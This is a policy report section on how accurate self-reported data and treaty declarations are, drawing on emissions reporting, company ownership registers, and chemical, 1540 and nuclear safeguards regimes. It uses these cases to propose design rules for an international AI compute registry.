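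A total can also change without any company filing a different report. China recently changed how it measures carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the new measure implies emissions grew by 7 percent from 2020 to 2025, while earlier official statistics indicated 14 percent. The difference is 700 million tonnes a year. China's computing totals probably changed in a similar way when officials began quoting speeds at a lower precision. A treaty body can detect such changes only if states submit the underlying counts and the method along with the total.

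### Verified reports in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System gives companies a financial reason to understate their emissions. Power stations, factories and airlines must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they report, and allowances cost money. An accredited verifier must approve each annual report. A company that surrenders too few allowances pays a fine of €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances.

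In the European system, the company chooses and pays the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial, but the safeguards are better. National accreditation bodies supervise the verifiers, and much of the evidence comes from a third party. An operator usually calculates its emissions from the fuel it burned, and the fuel supplier has its own record of the sale. The strictest standard for measuring fuel allows an uncertainty of 1.5 percent.

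A verifier can approve a report if the remaining errors add up to less than 5 percent of the site's emissions, or 2 percent at sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. Neither these tolerances nor the high compliance rate shows how large the errors actually are. Companies responsible for more than 99 percent of emissions regularly surrender enough allowances to cover the emissions they report, which may differ from what they emit. Finding the true error rate would take independent measurements at a random sample of sites, like the backchecks in Gujarat.

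The best-known frauds in the system involved the allowances, not the emissions reports. In 2008 and 2009, traders bought allowances abroad free of value-added tax, charged the tax when they resold them, and disappeared without paying it to the government. Europol estimated the loss at about €5 billion. In January 2011, the Commission suspended most transfers after thieves stole allowances from accounts in national registries. This doesn't show that the emissions reports were honest, because underreported emissions are harder to notice than unpaid tax.

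Europe's tolerances would be too loose for some compute treaties. If a verifier accepted a 2 percent error at a site with 100,000 H100s, 2,000 chips could be missing from the report. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in less than six days.

### Which errors would recur with chips

| Cause of error | Example | Effect on a compute registry |
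|---|---|---|
| Standard factors that don't fit the site | US methane | Small if operators count chips; large if officials estimate chips from megawatts or racks |
| Losses that the operator doesn't know about | US methane | Small; companies know what they bought, though some chips may go missing |
| Auditors who depend on the company | Gujarat | As serious as for emissions |
| Firms missing from the records | Chinese coal | Serious, above all under a low threshold |
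| A changed definition | Chinese carbon intensity | Serious for totals in FLOP/s; avoidable if states declare chips by model |

AI chips are expensive and have serial numbers, so an honest owner should be able to count them far more accurately than an oil company can estimate its leaks. Omission would then be a greater worry than miscounting. The emissions evidence mostly supports this. European operators who work from fuel records have to keep their errors to a few percent, while estimates based on emission factors have been off severalfold in some US basins. Coal illustrates the risk of omission. Although it is a physical product that companies buy and sell, its statistics were still badly wrong, apparently because many small firms had reported poorly or not at all.

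Experience with data centers is less reassuring about honest counting. Many sites in the first round of EU reporting gave implausible energy figures, although operators can read their electricity use from a meter. A new registry will probably receive some absurd chip counts in its first year, when many filers will be new to the forms. Chips can also be hard to trace. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites left about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. A serial number helps officials find a chip only if someone records where the chip goes after the first sale.

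Careless omission by small firms should matter less for compute than it did for coal. China's old statistics missed about 15 percent of the coal burned in 2012. In a country with 500,000 AI chips, the same share would be 73,000 chips. Small firms could hardly leave out that many by accident if a few large companies owned most of the chips, as they do worldwide. Small sites can also distort methane figures in a way that they can't distort chip counts, because an old well can leak far more than its output would suggest, while a small data center's power supply limits how many chips it can run. In parts of eight US basins, MethaneSAT traced 40 percent of emissions to areas with less than 7 percent of production.

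The emissions evidence is little help in judging the remaining problem, deliberate omission by large owners, because few companies have had a reason to hide an entire power station and doing so would be hard.

### The US reporting program

The United States may soon lose much of its emissions reporting. About 8,200 large emitters report every year to EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and EPA has used their data to compile its emissions inventory, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting requirement for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. The proposal treats the remaining category, petroleum, separately (NAM, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*).

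In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30. It changed nothing else, and EPA left the rest of the proposal for later action. Chemnick reported that the agency expected to complete the repeal by October, but it is unclear whether it did. The postponement alone delayed the data by up to seven months, long enough to miss two updates under a treaty that required one every 90 days.

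Companies wanted different outcomes. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the delay. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry sought weaker methane reporting but tried to save the federal system, which it relies on. Some foreign gas buyers are starting to set emissions standards for imports, which gives exporters a use for official figures. A compute registry would probably last longer if operators also benefited from it, for example through easier access to export licenses. They might still lobby for rules that made their figures look better.

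The program has proved harder to end than the duty to report computing clusters, which President Trump revoked in a day. EPA had to publish a proposal and consider comments, and five months later it had changed only a deadline. That process would have given treaty partners some warning. If the repeal goes through, however, the government could still produce a national inventory by relying more on emission factors and general statistics. The inventory could keep the same format and number of decimal places while using much less company data.

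## Accuracy of self-reported data: company ownership

Some of the people who report company ownership have strong reasons to lie, so ownership registers are better evidence about deliberate concealment than emissions reports are. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if through other companies. People often use shell companies, which have no real business of their own, to hold assets without putting their names on them.

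The buyer named on an invoice for AI chips may be a shell company, or a reseller that has since passed the chips on. Suppose one investor sets up 40 companies that each buy 400 H100s. The investor controls 16,000 chips, but a registrar who sees only company names will find 40 small holders. If the law requires reports from anyone with more than 1,000 chips, none of the 40 will appear to need to report. A threshold on total holdings works only if the registrar can find out when one person controls several companies.

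### The UK register before the reform

In June 2016 the United Kingdom became the first country to publish an open register of the people who control its companies. UK law calls them people with significant control. They include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence in some other way. Companies House, the government office that runs the register, published companies' filings without checking them.

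That autumn, thirty volunteer data scientists spent a weekend on the first three months of data. They found 2,160 owners listed as born in 2016 and a birth year of 9988, according to Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* Filers could type anything into the nationality field, and they entered over 500 versions of "British". In January 2018, the anti-corruption group Global Witness still found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. Only six people at Companies House were managing the register.

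Menus and age prompts can prevent most mistakes like these, and Companies House later added them to its form for new companies. Misleading entries are harder to deal with. Global Witness and the volunteer group DataKind UK searched more than 10 million company records from March 2018 for entries that broke the rules or formed suspicious patterns.

| Warning sign | Companies | Possible innocent explanation |
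|---|---|---|
| Declared that nobody had significant control | 335,010 | No shareholder has more than 25 percent |
| Named a foreign company from a country without an eligible stock exchange | 10,150 | The filer misunderstood the rules |
| Controlled by one of 31 people who each controlled over 100 companies | Over 9,000 | An agent sets up companies to sell to customers |
| Belonged to a circle of companies that controlled one another | 328 | A filing mistake, since UK law prohibits circular shareholding |

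Some patterns are hard to explain innocently. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3 percent of companies declared that nobody had significant control over them. At one business center in Leeds, 95 percent of 1,157 companies did. Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5 percent, but it was mainly counting companies that had filed nothing. A compute registry that measured its success by the share of operators filing would also overlook inaccurate filings.

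The problems persisted as the register grew. In a later study for the Tax Justice Network, Maria Jofre and Andres Knobel found that about 20 percent of 6.1 million entities named no individual owner. Many of these entities were probably following the law, because a company may name its UK parent instead. One entity listed 41 owners as each holding at least 25 percent of the votes, a total of at least 1,025 percent.

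Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) counts about 50,000 companies that named a foreign company as their owner. The first version counted 65,000, including about 600 that belonged to groups listed on a UK stock exchange. Some mistakes remain because a few British owners misspelled "England" in their addresses. The analysts excluded different companies than Global Witness did in 2018, so the two counts don't prove a fivefold rise.

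All of these methods detect only entries that contradict the rules or one another. They would not detect a false entry in which an oligarch names an employee as the owner and gives the employee's real date of birth. The volunteers in 2016 could not tell whether anyone had lied, and nobody has since measured how many of the plausible entries are false. Prosecutors did little to find out, bringing 43 cases under the ownership rules in 2016 and none in 2022.

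### Identity checks and the power to reject

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act of 2023 changed Companies House's role from mainly storing filings to something closer to regulating them. Since March 2024 it has been able to query filings, reject those that look wrong and remove false information. In the year to March 2026 it used its new powers on about 158,000 companies, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). By the end of that year it had removed 151,000 misused office addresses and redacted 77,900 company formation documents that contained people's personal data without their consent.

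Identity checks became compulsory on November 18, 2025. A director or controlling person proves their identity once, either online with the government or through an authorized agent, and receives a personal code to use for every company they run or control. The register previously had no reliable way to tell apart two people with the same name and month of birth, a problem the code also addresses.

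New directors had to confirm their identities at once, while existing ones had up to a year, depending on when their company's annual filing was due. At the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controlling persons had done so, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary 2026). *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador 2026) reports that by November 11, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4 percent were on a path to compliance or enforcement. The register had 5.5 million companies in March, so roughly 650,000 had yet to comply.

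The checks have improved the data. They led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Some companies seem to have updated their records in advance. In the week before the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 68 percent more changes of director than a year earlier. Over the next four and a half months, applications to close a company rose by 24 percent.

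But the 88 percent compliance rate may not hold for criminals. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) points out that most people on the register are honest, and getting them to comply is the easy part. By May 2026 Companies House had sent 983,000 letters about missed identity checks, but the penalties for missing them are small. Companies House can impose fines of up to £2,000, less than a tenth of the 2025 price of one H100. In September the first three directors the Insolvency Service prosecuted over the checks were fined £80 to £307, plus costs (Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026)).

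An identity check proves that a person exists but not that they control the company, so the oligarch's employee could pass it. Agents had checked 783,000 people by March 2026, about a fifth of those with codes. An agent paid by the client has some of the same incentives as the old auditors in Gujarat. By that March, Companies House had removed 56 agents from its list and suspended 74.

Trusts leave another gap. When a trust holds the shares, the company names the trustee who makes the decisions but may leave out the people who receive the money, as Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* explains. This is a serious flaw in a register meant to expose dirty money, but it would matter less for compute, because an inspector mainly wants to know who decides how the chips are used.

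### Property held through overseas companies

British property owned through offshore companies is the closest parallel to AI chips owned through shell companies. Since 2022, overseas companies that own land in the UK have had to report their beneficial owners to a separate Register of Overseas Entities. The Land Registry already records which company owns each property, so researchers had an independent list to compare with the new register.

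In *Catch me if you can* (2023), Advani, Poux and colleagues made that comparison for 152,000 properties. For 15,000, the company was missing from the register. For another 39,000, the company had registered but left out essential information, so even the police could not use the register to identify the real owner. The researchers attributed most of the gaps to flaws in the register's design, according to LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023). Better enforcement alone would therefore not have closed them.

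A company that fails to register can't easily sell, lease or borrow against its property. This restriction costs the government little and probably worries owners more than a fine does. By March 2026 Companies House had issued 445 penalties worth £23 million for failure to register, but it had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. But a ban on sales is a weak threat to an owner who plans to keep the asset. The owner of an AI cluster may run the chips until they are obsolete, so a compute registry would work better if it blocked access to something the owner needs every year, such as new chips or technical support from the chipmaker.

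### The American law that the Treasury stopped applying

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, which would not make the data public. Filing began in January 2024. That March, a federal judge in Alabama ruled the Act unconstitutional, but the order protected only the plaintiffs. In December, a judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, four weeks before the main deadline. The Supreme Court lifted that block in January 2025, and the last remaining nationwide block was lifted in February.

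In March 2025, when the courts were no longer blocking enforcement of the Act, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce it against domestic companies, and then exempted them in an interim rule. FinCEN made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still file reports, but they only have to list their foreign owners. Randall (2026) reported in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that the exemption covers 99.9 percent of the companies that once had to file.

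Congress never repealed the duty to report ownership. The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt more kinds of company, with the agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, if their reports would not be useful enough. The Treasury used this clause to exempt nearly every company, though the drafters presumably had narrow categories in mind.

This case shows that even an act of Congress protects a treaty commitment less than it seems to, because a future administration could exempt every US cloud provider from a reporting law without repealing it. The UK had a similar but milder problem when its ownership rules stayed in force while prosecutions fell to zero.

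The exemption for domestic companies may not last. A later Treasury Secretary could write a new rule, and the law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, doubts that the exemption is necessarily the end of the Act for those companies. But according to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, FinCEN is working with the National Archives to delete the data it had collected about Americans, so a new administration would have to collect it again.

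### Should outsiders see the data?

European law once let outsiders see company ownership registers only if they could show a legitimate interest. In 2018 the EU opened the registers to everyone. On November 22, 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down that change in a case from Luxembourg, where a company owner had argued that publication would expose the owner's family to kidnapping and extortion. The court accepted that openness could help prevent money laundering, but found that public access intruded on privacy more than was strictly necessary.

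Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, and several other countries followed. Police and tax authorities kept their access. A 2024 directive restored access for journalists, researchers and civil society groups working against financial crime, and gave member states until July 2026 to put those rules into national law.

The UK evidence supports public access to the register. Outsiders found the infant owners and the circles of companies because they could download the whole register and compare entries. Free access also greatly increased use, with searches of UK company data rising from about 6 million a year to over 2 billion after the government removed fees in 2015. Restricted access can be so awkward that hardly anyone uses it. In its first seven months, a service for requesting unpublished information about trusts that hold UK property received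 27 applications and approved eight.

Public registers can also put owners at risk. By March 2018, 199 people had persuaded Companies House to keep their details off the public register because they faced a serious risk of violence or intimidation. Since 2025, people have also been able to hide their signatures and most home addresses, which impersonators could use.

A public list of AI clusters would add security risks, so few governments are likely to publish one. They could still give the complete dataset to a small group of vetted researchers. The researchers would need to search all the entries together, because viewing one entry at a time would not reveal companies that own one another in a circle.

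### Rules for a compute registry

The registrar should check the identity of each owner and operator before accepting a first filing, and give each a permanent number. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* recommends unique identifiers. Operators should choose chip models from a menu, so that officials don't have to sort out different spellings of "H100". The registry should avoid the UK's 25 percent ownership threshold, because five investors with 20 percent each could leave the owner field blank. Every operator should instead have to name the person who decides how the chips are used.

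A registrar also needs the power to refuse a bad filing. Companies House lacked it for years and then had to remove hundreds of thousands of false addresses. Some false filings will look correct until someone checks them against another source. Five British companies with no genuine business reported turnovers of up to £642 million and named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. A phone call to an auditor would have exposed the fraud, and a call to the supplier could expose a false chip count.

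Penalties for a false filing should increase with the value of the hardware. A £307 fine might prompt a forgetful director to comply, but the owner of a $500 million cluster would ignore it.

Updates matter more for ownership than for hardware because chips can change hands without being moved. If the investor with 40 shell companies sold the companies themselves, all 16,000 chips would change hands, and no supplier, customs officer or electricity company would have any record of the sale. The registrar would learn of it only if the law required changes of control to be reported separately from changes in hardware. The UK first collected ownership data once a year and in 2017 began requiring companies to report changes within 28 days.

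The American case suggests that the law should also list its exemptions instead of letting a minister add to them, and should forbid the registrar to delete records while the treaty is in force.

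## How states have met earlier treaty reporting duties

After ratifying a compute agreement, a state would have to pass a law, staff an office, collect reports from companies and send the treaty body a declaration. Governments accepted similar duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a UN Security Council resolution on weapons materials, and nuclear safeguards agreements. Nearly all of them took some steps to comply, but many, including the United States, took years.

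### Chemical industry declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 29, 1997, bans chemical weapons. Industry uses many of the same ingredients to make ordinary products such as cloth and paper, so Article VI requires states to declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and the chemicals most closely related to them, Schedule 2 lists dangerous chemicals with smaller industrial uses, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk. States also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, inspects a selection of the declared plants.

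Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state sends an initial declaration when it joins and then reports every March on the previous year. To do so, it needs legal power over its own companies. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London nonprofit that helps states write the necessary laws, explains that governments must regulate the chemicals covered by the treaty wherever they have jurisdiction. Article VII also requires each state to pass laws, particularly ones that set criminal penalties, to inform the OPCW of them, and to set up a national authority.

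By July 31, 2025, all 193 member states except Somalia had a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Far fewer had implementing legislation. The table combines these figures with those from OPCW (2021).

| Legislation reported to the OPCW | 2013 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all the basic measures | 107 | 118 | 130 |
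| Covers some of them | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| None reported | 47 | 35 | 27 |

The basic measures are the minimum for a state with no declarable plants. A state with a chemical industry also needs the power to require declarations from companies and to let inspectors in. Only 118 states reported full rules on inspectors' access, and some states with declarable plants had not yet reported any of these additional measures.

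The figures are also less certain than they look, because states assess themselves. When a state doesn't answer the yearly request for an update, the OPCW generally leaves its previous status in place. Only 136 states answered in 2025, including nine of the 27 with no reported law. Some described weaker legislation than they had reported before, partly because officials had lost track of their own laws. Ministries don't always tell the national authority when they change a relevant rule.

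National laws can also fall behind the treaty. Members added chemicals to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm for only 82 states that the change applied. Some national laws refer to the treaty's list, but others reproduce it, and officials or legislators then have to amend the copy when the list changes. Thresholds in a compute treaty will probably need revising more often than the chemical treaty's schedules, so national laws should refer to the treaty's current thresholds instead of copying the numbers.

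### Late declarations and missing ones

States had until March 31, 2025, to declare their 2024 activities. By the end of May, 83 states had declared relevant activities, 69 of them on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) therefore put the on-time rate at 83 percent, counting a state as on time if it had sent at least part of its declaration by the deadline. Seven more declarations arrived after May, which lowered the rate to 77 percent.

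Ten of the 21 late states filed within a month. Six were more than 90 days late, and Kuwait's declaration arrived after 364 days, according to dates in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Under a compute treaty with updates every 90 days, those six would also have missed the next update. Timeliness did not improve the following year, when 66 states declared activities on time.

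Late filers include rich states with capable civil services. Ireland and Singapore, which both host many data centers, missed the deadline two years in a row, though by only a few days in the first year. China and the United States met it in both years.

The OPCW also has trouble telling why a state has sent no declaration. For 2024, 90 states declared activities, 11 said they had none, and the other 92 members sent nothing. Most of those 92 probably had nothing to declare, and the Convention doesn't require a nil return. But eight of them had declared activities for 2023, so the OPCW had to contact them to ask whether those activities had stopped. Tonga had still not sent its initial declaration. A compulsory nil return would take an official a few minutes and would reduce the number of states that the treaty body had to contact.

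An on-time declaration may still be false, so statistics on punctuality don't measure honesty. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), an audit by the US Congress's investigative agency, cites a State Department assessment that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not declared the full extent of their chemical weapons programs. That was one government's intelligence judgment, and the evidence on Syria is stronger. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and repeatedly amended its initial declaration over the following decade as OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions. Those gaps concerned weapons rather than industry.

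### The late US industry declaration

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four days before it took effect, then failed to declare its chemical industry for three years because officials had no legal power to make companies report.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 25, 1997 | The United States ratifies the Convention |
| April 29, 1997 | The Convention takes effect |
| May 23, 1997 | The Senate passes an implementing bill |
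| October 21, 1998 | The implementing law is enacted |
| June 1999 | An executive order tells agencies to write the regulations |
| July 21, 1999 | The Commerce Department proposes its rule |
| December 30, 1999 | The rule takes effect |
| March 30, 2000 | Companies' first filings are due |
| April 2000 | The United States submits its industry declaration |
| May 2000 | Industry inspections begin |

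Sources differ on the original deadline. GAO describes initial declarations as due within 30 days, or by the end of May 1997, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives July 1997. The U.S. declaration was nearly three years late by either date. *Chemical and biological weapon*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the United States as in technical noncompliance until April 2000.

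The Senate passed the bill unanimously (Congressional Research Service, 2001), so opposition to it doesn't explain the delay. Congress then attached the same provisions to a bill on sanctions against foreign suppliers of Iran's missile program, which President Clinton vetoed in June 1998. The provisions finally became law as part of a large spending package. The House and Senate never held the usual conference to settle the details, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), so supporters of the Convention couldn't use one to remove a provision that could let the government block a surprise inspection.

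The United States took 540 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force to pass its implementing law, and another 435 to issue the regulations. Companies then had 91 days to file, even though the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) required some of them to consult records from 1994. The companies' filing period was therefore about three of the 35 months between entry into force and the filing deadline. Companies filed with the Commerce bureau that later proposed the AI reporting rule. The filings then went to the State Department, as the national authority, and on to the OPCW. A US compute declaration could follow the same route.

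The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When it couldn't, it moved some of the inspections to other countries, and the Arms Control Association reports that governments resented having their industries inspected more than America's. By May 1, 2000, the OPCW had completed or begun 237 industry inspections, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Inspections of the newly declared US sites had not yet started. In BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), the Commerce Department announced that they would begin that month.

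Friction continued after the declaration. The department planned to host far fewer industry inspections than the OPCW wanted, citing a shortage of money and staff. It would accept only one team at a time, and each had to come at least a week after the last. A government that budgets for a compute registry but not for escorting inspectors could run into the same problem.

Australia avoided most of this by legislating early. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) provided for a national office, inspectors and a register of permits more than three years before the Convention took effect. The American law came late, but the United States is still filing under it 28 years later, whereas the 2023 order on computing clusters lasted less than 15 months.

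### Reports under Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. It requires every state to secure and account for related materials, control exports and borders, and outlaw such groups' efforts to get these weapons. No state had to ratify it, because the Council used its power to bind all UN members.

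The duty to report is softer. The Security Council called on states to submit a first report by October 28, 2004, on what they had done or intended to do, according to the UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. The committee consists of the Council's members, assisted by a small group of experts. It told the Council that 185 states had reported by March 2022. The latest was Mozambique, about 17 years after the deadline. In its next update, covering the period to March 2023, it had received no more first reports, so eight of the 193 UN members had still never filed one.

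The first-report rate of 96 percent can never fall, because a state that filed four pages in 2004 and nothing since still counts the same as one that updated its report last year. The Council has encouraged states to send more information but hasn't set a regular date for updates, so the rate doesn't show how many reports are out of date. A compute treaty that counted first declarations in this way would soon have a high reporting rate and very old data.

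The committee's experts record their findings on each state in a matrix, a long table with a row for each kind of measure and columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They fill it in from the state's reports and other official sources, then invite the state to comment. If a government cites a 2006 law that requires a license to export certain chemicals, for example, the experts mark the relevant box and enter the law's title. The mark means that they found a legal basis or some official action, but the committee warns that it doesn't prove full compliance.

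In this example, the customs service might have nobody who can recognize the chemicals, and the licensing office might never have refused an application. The box would look the same, because the committee doesn't inspect ports or test licensing offices. A compute treaty would face the same difficulty if states had to report only whether they had a registry law. They should also report results, such as the number of sites on the register, the number that officials visited last year and the number of errors they found.

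The committee's third comprehensive review of progress was due in 2021, but the pandemic delayed it. The committee held open consultations from May 31 to June 2, 2022, according to the United Nations. That November, 18 years after making the measures compulsory, the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032 and again described full implementation as a long-term task. WorldECR (2022), a trade journal on export controls, quotes the US representative as complaining that one unnamed Council member had blocked changes to make the committee more effective.

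Later work has relied mainly on help and persuasion. The UN 1540 Committee matches states that need assistance with governments and organizations that offer it. States can also write voluntary action plans, as Botswana and Mongolia did, according to the committee's *1540 Chair Quarterly Message Issue 26*. A plan lists a government's next steps, but nobody can force the government to take them.

### How nuclear records become state reports

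Nuclear safeguards require more of a national authority than the other two systems do. The standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires a state without nuclear weapons to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. European Union members do much of this accounting jointly through Euratom.

The operator divides a nuclear plant into areas where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. They weigh each batch, take samples where necessary, and enter the result in a ledger. The operator reports changes in inventory to the national authority, which should check them before passing them to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. The operator also counts all the material, usually once a year, and the state must report the result within 30 days of the count.

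Nuclear material accounts work like a chip inventory. They start with the opening stock, add what arrives and subtract what leaves. If a fuel plant's books show 12,100 kilograms of uranium and staff find 12,088, the national authority should ask about the missing 12 kilograms before the IAEA does.

The IAEA can also compare reports from two countries. If the plant exported 500 kilograms on May 10, its government must report the shipment by June 30, and the buyer's government must report the arrival. If an entry is missing or the two differ, the IAEA can ask about that specific shipment. A compute treaty could use the serial numbers of exported chips in the same way, if both countries recorded them.

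States can invite an IAEA advisory mission to review their accounting system. Few of the missions' reports are public, but the IAEA's yearly statements on safeguards have described recurring weaknesses. Some national authorities lack legal powers, money or technical skills. Others are not independent of the operators they oversee, or don't check operators' accounts well enough to keep errors out of the state's reports. The last two problems could easily affect compute registries too, since a small ministry might depend on a cloud provider to explain the provider's own filing.

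A capable state can also be unaware of what its own scientists have done. In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that researchers at a government institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The experiments had not appeared in the country's routine accounts. Officials said they learned of them while questioning laboratories for its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a newer agreement that requires states to disclose much more about their nuclear research.

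States with little or no nuclear material can sign a simplified agreement that suspends most of the routine work. The original version also excused them from sending an initial inventory. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this was a weakness because the agency had no statement from the state of what it held. The board changed the standard text to require an initial inventory, and most of these states have since accepted the change. A compute treaty could follow the revised model from the start, requiring one short declaration from every member and full reporting only from those with hardware above the threshold.

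### Why states fall behind

The causes overlap, but separating them helps to choose a remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No law | The United States until October 1998 | Legislate before the treaty takes effect |
| No staff or skills | Weak chemical and nuclear authorities | Training, shared software, a partner authority |
| Nothing to declare | Probably most of the 92 states that sent the OPCW nothing for 2024 | A short compulsory nil return |
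| Low priority | Draft laws that wait for years | Deadlines with consequences, pressure on ministers |
| Reluctance | Syria | Inspections and independent evidence |

Lack of staff was the usual explanation in the early years. GAO found in 2004 that 126 of the Convention's 161 members had a national authority, but US and OPCW officials thought many of these offices were ineffective because they lacked staff and money. Staffing was still a problem in 2025, when some states told the OPCW that turnover and limited expertise made it hard even to describe their own laws.

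Low priority now seems to explain more of the missing legislation. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, and some have been stalled for years. In many of these countries the chemical industry is small or absent, so a minister gains little by spending parliament's time on the bill. The American delay had a similar cause, although the United States had a large chemical industry and plenty of lawyers.

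Reluctance is the hardest cause of missed reports to identify from outside, because an unwilling government can say it lacks staff. Offering help can test that claim. If a state refuses free software, training and a visiting expert and still doesn't file, lack of capacity becomes a less convincing explanation.

### Which remedies worked?

Model laws and drafting help have probably helped many of the Convention's members pass laws to carry it out. In 2004, fewer than 40 percent of members had laws against the activities it bans, according to GAO. By 2025, 67 percent had legislation covering all the basic measures. The comparison is rough because members agreed on new criteria in 2013. Some of the later increase may also reflect better reporting, since the number of states answering the OPCW's yearly request rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025.

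The remaining states need votes in parliament more than help with drafting. From 2021 to 2025, the number of states with full basic legislation grew by three a year, and at that rate the other 63 would take about 21 years. The OPCW has started to approach politicians directly, inviting four decision-makers from one country to learn why the law mattered and how to get a bill adopted. That seems a better use of money than another model law, though there is no public evidence yet that the visit led to a law.

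The effect of training is harder to judge because nobody has compared similar states with and without it. Training makes sense where officials want to file but don't know how. The OPCW holds workshops and pairs experienced authorities with newer ones. The IAEA runs courses and began a longer support program with seven states in 2020. A trained official may move to another job, so written procedures and a second trained person are also worth paying for.

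Governments have set up different domestic arrangements for carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. China brings the relevant ministries together in a joint meeting and has a parallel arrangement at local level, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Britain requires a minister to report to Parliament every year; one such report is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. India planned for its national authority to check declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the plan published by the legal database Indian Kanoon. Such checks should catch errors before the declarations reach the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

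Deadlines have helped mainly by showing which states are late. In 2003 the Convention's members adopted an action plan for passing the necessary laws by 2005, and 20 years later a third of them still lack full basic legislation. Punctuality has improved only modestly. Nearly a third of members missed the deadline for annual declarations in 2003, compared with 23 percent of declaring states for 2024. The OPCW asks states to warn it if they expect to be late, but only Denmark had done so by the 2025 deadline, and 21 states then filed late.

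None of these deadlines carried a serious automatic penalty. A compute treaty could impose one by making chip imports depend on an up-to-date declaration, much as Belfield proposes to limit exports of the most advanced chips to states in good standing. This would give a government that wanted to build data centers a strong reason to keep its declaration current. It would have less effect on the United States, where many of the chips' designers are based, or on China, which increasingly makes its own chips.

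### A few states hold most of the compute

The OPCW needs declarations from about 90 states with relevant activities, but compute is much more concentrated. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. If every member of a 100-state treaty except the United States filed on time, the reporting rate would be 99 percent, but the declarations could cover at most about 28 percent of that compute. The treaty body should therefore publish both the number of states that have filed and the estimated share of compute their declarations cover.

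This concentration makes the task easier because a treaty body could put most of its early effort into a few governments, all with enough lawyers and engineers to run a registry. But the body could not make up for a failure by one of them. When the United States failed to declare its chemical plants, the OPCW could still do useful work elsewhere, whereas a compute treaty without American data would have little to verify.

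A delay would also do more damage now than in the 1990s. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chip sales, a register last updated 35 months ago would omit 93 percent of the current total. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first register. Congress took more than four times as long just to pass the chemical weapons law, so the United States would need its compute law in place before ratification.

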